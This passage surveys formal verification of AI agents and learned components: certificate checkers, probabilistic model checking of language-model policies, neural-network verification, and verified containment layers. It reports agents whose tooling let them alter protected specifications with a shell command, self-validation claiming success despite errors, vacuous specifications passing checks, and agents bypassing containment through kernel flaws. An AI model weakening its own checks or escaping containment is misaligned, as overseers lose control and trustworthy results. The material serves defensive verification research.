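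Whole repositories are harder because their proofs depend on one another. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications in Ye and colleagues' test but finished only 27 of the 43 repositories. The specifications it failed to prove tended to cluster around a few shared invariants it had not found. Almost all successful runs built a library of lemmas that several proofs used. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its system, which keeps a persistent record of the proof's structure, solved up to 26 of the same 43 repositories, while the ordinary coding agents in that comparison solved at most three.

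AI agents have also helped to verify a complete operating-system kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved that xv6, a small Unix-like system used in teaching, maintains its internal invariants in every execution of a detailed model of the hardware. The proof covers eight processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment. It has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, roughly 240 for each of the 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The work took 102 days, uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, and required a lot of human direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach, and their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

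The xv6 theorem covers programs that nobody has verified. A user can run any program in a sandbox, and the proof treats it much like an oracle, assuming nothing about what it does. The program can print anything, but it can't corrupt the kernel. The theorem covers only safety properties, though, and doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another.

### Zero-Trust Formal Methods

Solver-based tools such as Verus do not have a small kernel to check the solver's work. When a solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them by substitution, but the user normally has to trust an "unsatisfiable" result. Philipp (2026) found in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that the widely used SMT solver z3 and the solver clasp both returned "unsatisfiable" for some problems that have solutions.

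Philipp's remedy is to require a certificate, a list of reasoning steps that a simpler program can check. Consider four clauses about x and y:

$$(1)\; x \lor y \qquad (2)\; x \lor \lnot y \qquad (3)\; \lnot x \lor y \qquad (4)\; \lnot x \lor \lnot y$$

The certificate first states that x must be true, citing clauses 1 and 2. To verify this, the checker sets x to false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false, so no values satisfy all four clauses. The checker doesn't have to search for these steps because the solver already found them.

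The project covers four kinds of output:

- "Unsatisfiable" answers from SAT solvers, which handle formulas made of true-or-false variables like the one above.
- "Unsatisfiable" answers from z3, including reasoning about arithmetic, bits and some floating-point operations.
- Answers from clingo, which uses clasp to solve problems stated as logical rules. The certificates cover claims that no solution exists and claims that a solution is optimal.
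- The last step of Verus's translation, which turns an intermediate form of the program into queries for z3.

AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. For each certificate format, they defined in Isabelle what the formulas mean and which steps a checker may accept. They then proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's claim is true, and used Isabelle to generate a checker from the definitions. For most formats, other agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. After the review, the software tried to block the agents implementing the specifications from changing them.

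Verifying the checkers with Verus could have been circular, because Verus relies on z3, which the project was meant to avoid trusting. Philipp therefore ran the checkers on every z3 answer that Verus had used to verify them. The Isabelle checkers avoid this circularity because their proofs do not depend on Verus.

The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages. Three of these packages were the new checkers and the other 17 were the project's own examples, so the result does not show how many queries from other software would pass. For clingo, both checkers accepted the certificates from 15,662 of the 15,693 runs that attempted to produce one.

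Checking the Verus queries took 1,345 seconds on a laptop, about as long as Verus itself. The ratio varied widely, and for the package containing the clingo checker, checking took about seven times as long as verification. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, and the specifications for a person to review came to about 5,100 lines. Philipp does not report the cost of the AI usage and did not try to minimise it.

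Several links in the chain remain unproved:

- **The rest of Verus's translation.** Philipp knows of three bugs in the earlier steps that allow a false claim to pass.
- **The match between the two sets of specifications.** The Rust versions copy the Isabelle definitions line by line, but only review and testing support the match.
- **The expansion of clingo's rules.** Before solving, clingo replaces rules that contain variables with specific cases, and the certificates cover only the expanded version.
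- **The specifications themselves.** No proof can show that they express what people meant. For example, the theorem would allow a checker to reject valid certificates.

The project's history suggests that these gaps matter. Six reviews examined the definitions for the Verus translation step, and four of them found errors, although the agents' own validation program had reported success every time. In one case, two programs read the same symbol differently, and a false result passed both. Philipp also tested the defences by attacking them. The checkers rejected every false certificate, but the surrounding tools had six gaps, one of which let an agent change a protected specification with an ordinary shell command. Philipp closed these gaps, though the protection still runs under the same user account as the agents. The evidence for the checkers is therefore stronger than the evidence for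 the process that produced them.

### When the search fails

A proof can cover far more cases than a list can, as Drechsler and Plump's induction over policy versions did. It can also show why a property holds, which a completed search may not do.

Unlike a completed search of a finite model, a failed search for a proof leaves open whether the property holds. The property may be false, the invariant may need strengthening, or the prover may have stopped too soon.

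AI provers sometimes give up on true statements. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 ten of their most expensive theorems. It gave up on every one within about two minutes at its lowest effort setting, but proved all ten at the two highest settings. Li and Wang found a similar effect with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which at first proved 17 of their 159 programs. After they gave it a file of general advice, including lemmas and templates for proofs about loops, it proved 34 more.

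Better search does not change which proofs the kernel will accept. Similarly, in a small program-repair experiment by Lu (*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, 2026), feedback from counterexamples cut the average number of checker calls from 1,094 to about 10 without changing which tasks were solvable.

Ganguly and colleagues' system looks for a proof of either a statement or its negation, to distinguish false statements from unproved ones. If it finds neither proof, they treat the result as no evidence either way. Ye and colleagues apply a similar rule to errors in their benchmark. An AI agent that claims that a specification is faulty has to prove that no program could satisfy it, or that it conflicts with the other specifications.

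A prover can waste hours on a false statement, so it often helps to look for counterexamples first. Ganguly and colleagues' system has an optional step that tests statements on sample inputs before the proof search begins.

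## Putting the learned component inside the model

The proof of the spending cap needed no facts about the language model, because the guard enforced the cap whatever the language model output. Other questions depend on what the learned component does. For example, a taxi's chance of running out of fuel depends on where its driver chooses to go. To answer such a question, a checker can run the trained component on each reachable state and build its outputs into the model. The result applies only to that component and is usually a probability.

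### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities don't depend on how the system reached the current state. An MDP can also attach a reward or a cost to each action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless, deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. Applying such a policy to an MDP produces a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state.

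Suppose an agent is trying to buy a concert ticket. It is in one of three states: still looking, holding a genuine ticket, or holding a fake. While it is looking, it can try the official seller or an online marketplace.

| Action | Genuine ticket | Fake ticket | Still looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the official seller | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Try the marketplace | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Let x be the probability that the agent ends up with a fake. If its policy is to try the official seller, it can get a fake on this attempt or, if it is still looking afterwards, on a later attempt with the same odds. So x = 0.01 + 0.80x, which gives x = 0.05. For the marketplace, x = 0.05 + 0.50x, so x = 0.10, which is twice the risk. The expected number of attempts, n, is calculated similarly. For the official seller, n = 1 + 0.80n, so n = 5, compared with 2 for the marketplace.

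A larger model has one such equation for each state s:

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s, \pi(s), s')\, x_{s'}$$

Here π(s) is the action the policy picks in s, and P gives the probability of moving from s to s′ under that action. The equation applies to every state except bad states, where x is 1, and states from which no path leads to a bad state, where x is 0. To find the lowest risk any policy could achieve, the checker uses the available action that gives the smallest sum in each state, instead of π(s).

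People often write these models in the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Storm, another probabilistic model checker, also reads this language. Both tools accept properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express requirements such as "the probability of eventually holding a fake is at most 0.1". *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives a tutorial on Storm.

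When the policy is a neural network, the checker builds the Markov chain by explicit-state search, running the network in each new state and following only the action it outputs. The checker uses only these outputs, so the method works for a network of any size or design, though a slow network makes the check slow.

### A language model as the policy

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, did this with five small language models. For each reachable state, their tool wrote a prompt describing the state, ran the language model and extracted an action from the reply. Storm then computed the probability of a bad event in each of three environments:

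- A taxi has to reach a gas station before its fuel runs out.
- An agent crosses a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.
- A trader buys and sells stock, and goes bankrupt if left with neither money nor stock.

The table gives the probability of the bad event, with the number of reachable states in brackets. The last row is a baseline policy from reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error.

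| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls in the lake | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

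Mistral's perfect safety score on the lake is misleading because the agent never reaches the goal. The goal is at least six moves from the start, and the agent can reach only four positions. The only policy that fits these numbers always chooses "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge forever.

In the taxi environment, each language model's chain has exactly as many transitions as states, so there is only one possible run. Simulating it once would have given the same answer. DeepSeek's result also partly depends on the surrounding software, because two of its replies contained no valid action.

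The guarantee applies to a specific combination of language model, prompt wording, parser and random seed. Gross and colleagues fixed the seeds so that the same prompt would always produce the same reply, but a different seed could produce a different policy. Each prompt described only the current state. An agent that remembers its conversation would need a separate state for every history that could affect its choice, and DeepSeek took more than four hours even with the lake's 17 states.

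### Generated text as a Markov chain

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. This is a Markov chain in which each state is the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible continuations of just five tokens.

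*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps the randomness but uses a smaller Markov chain. At each step, the tool keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α, up to a maximum of k tokens. It stops after L tokens. The probability of the discarded tokens goes to a dead-end state. A scoring program rates each text, for example by whether it leans towards male or female terms, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a given score.

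| Opening text and property | α, k, L | Language model | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because", male terms | 0.8, 15, 5 | Mistral 7B | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| | | Llama 2 7B | 188,108 | 0.0003 |
| "Lolita, light of my life,", close match to the novel | 0.9, 5, 5 | Gemma 7B | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| | | Gemma 2B | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| "The exam was", positive sentiment | 0.9, 5, 4 | Gemma 7B | 185 | 0.10 |
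| | | Llama 2 7B | 690 | 0.01 |

These probabilities are lower bounds for the full language model. With α = 0.8, the kept tokens may cover only 80% of the probability at each step, or less if the limit of k comes first. At 80% per step, the kept texts cover only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the probability after five steps. The discarded texts could also contain male terms, so a result of 0 would show only that none of the kept texts has the property. The chance of reaching a dead end in the same chain would give the total probability removed by the cuts, but Gross and colleagues do not report it.

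They tested the cuts in one small case, with two tokens of output from Gemma 2B. Raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the probability of male terms from 0.004 to 0.005. The cuts could cause larger errors in longer texts. The Mistral check in the table took more than 13 hours for five tokens.

Each result also applies to only one prompt. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" made male terms much more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock", so checking one prompt gives little evidence even about close paraphrases. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses the same kind of Markov chain to study harmful output.

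### Networks that a language model wrote

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write a policy rather than act as one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro received a PRISM model of an environment and wrote every weight of a small neural network, which was never trained. Storm then checked the network.

This is possible because small networks can express rules exactly. Many networks use the function relu(z) = max(0, z). If fuel is a whole number, then

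$$\text{relu}(\text{fuel} - 3) - \text{relu}(\text{fuel} - 4)$$

is 1 when fuel is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. Further neurons can combine such tests into rules like "if fuel is low and the taxi is empty, drive to the gas station".

The environments were the frozen lake (17 states), a stock market (14,551 states) and a taxi that has to complete two jobs (8,560 states). The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In all 18 runs, the first step produced a network with the best achievable probability of success, before any repairs. That probability was 0.822 for reaching the goal on the lake and 1 in the other two environments.

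Gross then checked the six taxi networks, unchanged, on a version with three jobs and 16,496 states. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. The first check could not have revealed this failure, because its runs ended after the second job.

A further experiment added a safety requirement that, until both jobs are done, the taxi must never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs ended with a network that met this requirement with probability 1. In one run, the language model first wrote a network that met the requirement but chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. Gross showed it the mistakes, and its revised network chose optimally in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0. After a round of feedback from Storm, the network met the requirement again.

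Accuracy weights every state equally, including states the policy never visits. A network can be wrong in most states and still succeed if none of the errors affects its route, but one error in a state it always reaches can make every run fail.

These guarantees are easier to reproduce than those for a language model acting as the policy, because the finished network is fixed and deterministic. They apply only to that network, not to others the language model might write. The method is also limited to memoryless policies and environments small enough for Storm. The PRISM models are public, so they, or suitable policies for them, may have been in the language models' training data.

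### Claims about every input in a region

Querying a policy state by state works only if there are finitely many states. A camera image or a sensor reading has far too many possible values. Neural-network verification instead tries to prove a claim about every input in a stated region at once. A typical claim is that an image classifier gives the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε.

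One approach turns the network into a set of constraints and uses a solver to search for an input that violates the claim. Another, bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If every value in the output range satisfies the claim, the claim holds for every input within the starting ranges.

The fuel test above shows why this can be hard. Suppose fuel can be any real number from 0 to 10, and the claim is that the output stays between 0 and 1. The first relu term ranges from 0 to 7 and the second from 0 to 6. Subtracting these ranges gives −6 to 7, which is too wide to prove the claim, because the subtraction doesn't account for both terms depending on the same fuel level.

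Splitting the region solves the problem. When fuel is below 3, both terms are 0. From 3 to 4, the second term is 0 and the first is between 0 and 1. Above 4, the output is (fuel − 3) − (fuel − 4), which is 1. The strongest tools combine bound propagation with this kind of splitting, known as branch and bound, although a large network can require splitting the region into an enormous number of pieces.

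Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a claim and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

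The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows the winner's results on some of them.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
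| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |

Size is only part of the difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer problems allowed changes to the whole image and left out cases that a simple method could solve. Transformers, the design behind language models, also contain more kinds of hard-to-bound operations. Even the smallest language model in the taxi experiment, with 1.5 billion parameters, is about 11 times the size of VGG-16.

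The result also depends on the region being checked. Each sentence problem is built by generating rewordings of a sentence, converting the sentence and its rewordings to lists of 30 numbers, and drawing a box around the results. The claim that the classifier gives the correct label throughout the box was false in 662 of the 1,080 cases. But a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

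The proofs that tools report are not always reliable. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, including one from the winner. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than any other tool. This score is weak evidence because the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and ACT gave 10 wrong answers elsewhere. Many tools also assume exact real arithmetic, but the networks run with rounding.

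### Computed, sampled and estimated probabilities

Storm's results are exact in that they account for every run of the model, but they can contain a small numerical error because Storm often solves its equations by repeated approximation. The default precision is one in a million. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1 in a model of a children's board game, Storm computed the best chance of winning as 0.58 instead of 0.63.

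Simulation gives an estimate instead. If the ticket-buying agent always tries the official seller, its true risk of getting a fake is 5%, and an estimate from 1,000 simulated runs will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of that. Rare events are harder to measure. If a disaster happens once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. But sampling needs no model, so a tester can run the real agent with its memory, randomness and full vocabulary. None of the studies above could keep all three.

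Storm's answer is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. Suppose the 0.01 chance of a fake from the official seller came from records of 1,000 attempts, 10 of which produced fakes. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the chance of still looking stays at 0.80, the agent's overall risk x is this rate divided by 0.2, so it could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

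An interval MDP makes this uncertainty explicit by giving a range for each probability. In the board game, Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die face vary from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The die's bias then mattered much more than the player's strategy. The best chance of winning ranged from 0.43 with an unfavourable die to 0.80 with a favourable one.

For AI agents, the probabilities often have to come from observation. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs and applies statistical error bounds when it issues safety warnings. Such a chain reflects the conditions under which the runs took place, which an attacker can change.

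Combining estimates adds another risk. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks, 0.01% get past both when the misses are independent, but 1% do when both filters miss the same attacks. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that methods assuming independence can severely underestimate the risk when an agent uses several tools in sequence. It instead calculates the risk by optimising over joint probabilities.

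A probability of exactly 0 is less sensitive to such errors, because it depends only on which transitions are possible. If the official seller never sells fakes, an agent that buys only there never gets one, whatever the other probabilities are. But records alone cannot show that the seller never sells fakes. Even 1,000 attempts without a fake are compatible with a rate of about 0.3% per attempt, or an overall risk of 1.5%.

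## How the oracle's domain bounds the guarantee

A claim proved for every answer in an oracle's domain holds for any component whose answers lie in that domain, so the choice of domain determines which components the guarantee covers. By contrast, a probability computed for one language model does not carry over to its replacement.

### Four ways to model an unknown component

The table shows the main choices for the spending guard, which receives a request d and may pay out at most 3 units in total.

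| Oracle domain | Example | Components covered |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer | d is always 1 | A component that only ever requests 1 |
| A finite list | d is 0, 1, 2 or 3 | Any component that keeps to the list |
| Every value of a type | d is any byte, from 0 to 255 | Any component whose requests reach the guard as bytes |
| Every value that meets an assumption | d is any byte up to 252 | Any component that meets the assumption |

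Fixing the oracle's answer helps reproduce a known bug but gives weak evidence of safety. If d is always 0, even the faulty guard that tests only d ≤ 3 never overspends. A finite list of answers suits a component that actually chooses from a fixed set of options. Drechsler and Plump's model is an example, though it also relies on outside software to label the evidence correctly.

Verification languages have an instruction called havoc for covering every value of a type. After "havoc d", the verifier must assume that d may be any value its type permits. It usually leaves d as an unknown in the formula it sends to the solver instead of trying the values one at a time, so it can handle types with far too many values to list.

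Adding "assume d ≤ 252" after the havoc narrows the domain, because the verifier then ignores every run with a larger d. If the real component breaks the assumption, its behaviour goes unchecked. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because no run satisfies them and the verifier then accepts any claim about what happens next. This happens, for example, if a programmer writes "assume d ≤ 252" in one place and "assume d ≥ 253" in another. Some claims still need an assumption. Dennis and colleagues' search robot, for example, finds the trapped person only if the person stays still, and models of the physical world generally depend on assumptions like this.

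A result for a larger domain carries over to a smaller one. If every answer in D′ is also in D, every run with answers from D′ is also a run with answers from D. So if no run over D breaks the cap, no run over D′ does. The reverse fails because D can have runs that D′ lacks.

Claims that some run exists carry over from a smaller domain to a larger one. For example, a run over D′ that spends the whole budget is also a run over D. Claims that combine "every" and "some" may not carry over even from a larger domain to a smaller one. With requests from 0 to 3, every reachable state has some request that the guard allows, because it always allows 0. If 0 is removed from the domain, the claim fails as soon as the total reaches 3.

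### A one-byte counter

Suppose the guard stores spent in one byte, and requests are bytes too. A byte holds values from 0 to 255, and larger sums wrap around, so 255 + 1 gives 0. The guard computes

$$\text{sum} = (\text{spent} + d) \bmod 256.$$

If sum ≤ 3, it pays d and stores sum as the new value of spent. Otherwise, it refuses.

The guard only stores sums that have passed its test, so the counter never exceeds 3, whatever the requests are. A verifier would confirm this invariant even if the agent had emptied the account. To state the cap, the model therefore needs a second variable, paid, an ordinary whole number that tracks how much money has left the account. It is a ghost variable, meaning that it appears in the model but not in the running program. The property to check is paid ≤ 3.

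The property holds for requests from 0 to 252 because the largest possible sum, 3 + 252 = 255, fits in a byte. Nothing wraps, so paid always equals spent. The guard correctly handles all 4 × 253 = 1,012 pairs of a total and a request.

If the agent has already spent 3, a request for 253 breaks the cap. The sum is 256, which wraps to 0, so the guard pays because 0 ≤ 3, and `paid` rises to 256. The counter is now 0, so the agent can request 3 and then 253 again, gaining 256 units each time.

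Extending the domain from 252 to 255 adds 12 pairs, and half of them fail:

| Already spent | Requests that wrap and get paid |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 255 |
| 2 | 254, 255 |
| 3 | 253, 254, 255 |

Of the four domains in the first table, only havoc over all bytes exposes the bug.

The earlier Lean proof of the spending cap does not cover the byte guard, because addition in Lean's `Nat` type never wraps. A result carries over to a smaller oracle domain only if the rest of the model stays the same.

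There are two simple repairs:

- **Reject large requests before adding.** Refusing any d above 252 is enough to prevent wrapping. Refusing any d above 3 is more natural, since no such request could fit the budget anyway.
- **Use wider arithmetic.** If the guard converts both numbers to 16 bits before adding them, the largest sum is 3 + 255 = 258, which fits easily. Converting the result afterwards is too late, because the sum has already wrapped.

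With either repair, the cap holds for all 1,024 pairs. In the first repair, a line of code also enforces the limit of 252 on the language model's requests, which had been an assumption about an unverified component.

Even havoc covers only the values that reach the guard. Suppose the language model writes "259" and the parser keeps only the lowest eight bits. The guard then receives a request for 3 and approves it. If the payment code reads the original text, it pays 259. The proof about the guard is still correct, but it doesn't cover the parser's error, which happened before the guard received its input.

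### When small cases settle every case

Checking a few values sometimes settles the question for infinitely many, usually because the program treats all the values alike. Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe, in *On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset*, call a program data-independent with respect to a type if it can only input, output and copy values of that type and test whether two of them are equal. An example is a relay that forwards messages without reading them. Swapping one message for another throughout a run doesn't change what the relay does.

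A small-model theorem gives a threshold size for some class of systems. If there is no counterexample up to that size, there is none at any size. Pnueli, Ruah and Zuck proved such a theorem in *Automatic Deductive Verification with Invisible Invariants* for systems of N similar processes whose identity numbers the program may compare only for equality.

One of their examples is a program in which processes take turns using a shared resource. The processes could be AI agents that edit the same file. Each process is idle, waiting, using the resource or leaving. A shared flag x starts at 1. A waiting process may start using the resource only if x = 1, and it sets x to 0 as it does so. When it finishes leaving, it sets x back to 1.

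The claim is that two processes never use the resource at once. A suitable inductive invariant is that at most one process is using or leaving, and that no process is using or leaving while x = 1. If the inductive proof succeeds for two and three processes, Pnueli and colleagues' theorem implies that the claim holds for every larger number of processes.

To see why, suppose that with 1,000 processes some step breaks the invariant. At most three processes matter, namely the one that took the step and the two that now conflict. If we delete the rest, the invariant still holds before the step, because removing processes cannot create a conflict. The step is still permitted, because it depends only on x and the state of the process taking it. The same two processes still conflict after the step. So any failure with 1,000 processes implies a failure with at most three.

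For invariants about pairs of processes, the general threshold is 2b + 3, where b is the number of variables that hold a process's identity. Each such variable can point to one further process before the step and another after it. This example has none, so its threshold is 3. For invariants about one process at a time, the general threshold is 2b + 2.

The theorem concerns the steps of an inductive proof, so someone still has to find an invariant. Pnueli and colleagues automate this search by model checking a small system and generalising the result to any N. The method can fail to find an invariant, but it does not prove false claims. They used it on a cache protocol, in which clients request shared or exclusive access to a piece of stored data. Using only the four-client version, they proved that when one client has exclusive access, no other client has any access, regardless of the number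 of clients.

Cutoffs apply the same idea directly to model checking. *Parameterized model checking of token-passing systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014) describes a result by Emerson and Namjoshi about processes that pass a token one way around a ring. For a certain class of temporal-logic properties, checking rings up to a cutoff size shows whether they hold for every larger ring. For properties that relate any two processes, the cutoff is a ring of four processes.

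Lazić and colleagues used a different method for programs that use arrays, such as memory systems. It models the memory as infinite, both in its number of addresses and in the values it can store. The infinite model can match every run of a finite memory, so a property that holds in every run of the infinite model also holds for a finite memory of any size. They used this method to verify that an interface combining several unreliable memories always returns the last value written to an address, provided the number of faults stays within a chosen limit. The procedure always finishes, but it can reject a property that every finite memory satisfies, because the infinite model has runs that no finite memory has.

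None of these theorems applies to the byte counter. The guard adds requests together and tests whether the sum is at most 3, and data independence allows neither operation. The guard's behaviour also changes if 252 and 253 are swapped. A tester who checked the domains {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on would see the first 253 pass and the 254th fail.

### The small-scope hypothesis

People often check small cases without any theorem to justify stopping there. Alloy, a language for modelling software designs, comes with a tool that searches for counterexamples containing a limited number of objects, such as five users and five files. Momtahan explains in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* that users of the tool rely on the small-scope hypothesis that "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked".

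This is an empirical claim about the mistakes people make, and it allows for exceptions. A small-model theorem rules exceptions out, but only for systems that meet its conditions. *Towards a small model theorem for data independent systems in Alloy* (Momtahan, 2005) proves one for a language close to Alloy. For each data-independent type, the theorem gives a size beyond which searching cannot find anything new.

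Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*. They planted faults in correct implementations of linked data structures, ran every legal input up to a certain size, and measured how well the tests caught the faults. A high detection rate in such a study supports the hypothesis for similar programs and faults, but gives little reason to expect a similar rate for arithmetic in a spending guard.

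In the byte counter, the shortest counterexample is only two requests long, but one of the requests must be large. A search limited to requests below 100 would miss it, however many steps it covered. A small search can still find the bug if the person building the model thinks to shrink the counter too. A four-bit counter wraps at 16, so the guard fails at a request for 13.

### Containment Verification

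In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply havoc to the containment layer, the software that connects a language model to the outside world by carrying out the actions the model chooses. Their Dafny code represents the AI as a method with the return type Action and no body, so Dafny has to assume that the method could return any value of that type. The type lists the kinds of action the software accepts and their arguments.

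Each step of the containment layer starts in a state s, receives an action a, emits an event e and ends in a state s′. An event might be reading a file or calling a tool. If the layer rejects an action, it emits an event with no external effect. The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy.

The proof relates two models, a simple one (M) and a detailed one (I), which receive the same actions. Refinement requires a way of matching their states and events that meets three conditions:

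1. The starting states match.
2. If two states match and I takes a step on action a, then M can take a step on the same action that emits a matching event and leads to a matching state.
3. For every such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies its policy Π_M, then I's step satisfies its policy Π_I.

The theorem is that if M satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, and I refines M, then I satisfies its policy no matter what chooses the actions.

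The proof starts with any run of I. The starting states match by condition 1, and condition 2 then lets us build a run of M, one step at a time, with the same actions. M satisfies its policy on every action sequence, including this one, so by condition 3 every step of the original run satisfies Π_I. The proof holds whether the AI acts at random or plans its actions using everything it has seen, because either way it produces some sequence of actions.

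The byte counter shows how the conditions can catch a bug. Let M be the guard with whole-number arithmetic and I the guard with a byte, and let their states match when the totals are equal. Every step matches for requests up to 252. But with a total of 3 and a request for 253, guard I pays and moves to 0, while guard M rejects the request and stays at 3. Condition 2 fails, so refinement can't be proved under this matching. After either repair, both guards reject the request.

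The theorem itself is short, and most of the work is in showing that real software meets its conditions. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A PocketFlow program is a graph whose nodes perform tasks. Each node emits an action, and the framework follows the connection with that label to the next node. They verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action, using three rules:

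- The agent reads a file only if its path is under the workspace folder.
- The agent calls a tool only if the tool is on an approved list.
- The agent takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. A small unverified program feeds the AI's actions into the Python code. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, that code recorded only permitted events. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

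### Checks against empty specifications

Claude models wrote the specification, the formal models and the proofs. An AI system that can see the code might write a specification that merely restates what the code does, which any implementation would pass. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the step that writes the safety property. That step received only a description of the interface and a template listing the kinds of property to state.

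The results also had to pass three tests, or gates, before the final verification:

1. **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
2. **Vacuity.** The system strips the invariant down to a basic check that the data is well formed, and empties the proofs. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
3. **Discrimination.** A language model introduces a plausible error into the proof file. Verification must fail again.

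If a gate failed, the AI could revise only the proof file, so it could not pass by weakening the property.

Moon and Varshney ran the system four times on two PocketFlow programs, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every part passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the graph, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

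One specification passed everything but failed to check an important rule. The document program may read only documents on an approved list, but the template had fields for tool calls and none for documents. When the AI could not see the code, it recorded document reads as tool calls and proved that they were all on the approved list. When it could see the code, it recognised the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty throughout. "Every recorded tool call is approved" was then true because no tool calls were recorded. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state.

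The experiment gives limited evidence for hiding the code. With the file-reading program, the AI did not write the empty specification that hiding the code was meant to prevent, even when it could see everything. With the document program, hiding the code helped, but only because the AI happened to reuse a field intended for something else.

### The premises behind "universal"

Moon and Varshney call their guarantee universal, and it covers every possible value of the Action type, in any order. It extends from the formal model to a deployed agent only if two further premises hold.

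The theorem's first assumption is that every external effect passes through the typed interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can also run Python code that opens a network connection directly, the theorem does not cover that connection. It also does not cover effects caused by operating system bugs. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, as a reason not to rely on sandboxes alone. But a verified containment layer can run on the same kernel, and an agent that exploited such a flaw could also bypass that layer. They recommend using both sandboxes and a verified layer.

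A very broad action can satisfy this premise and still make the guarantee almost worthless. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", everything the command does has passed through the interface, but the policy applies to a single event and cannot control its consequences. The guarantee's strength therefore depends on how narrow the interface is.

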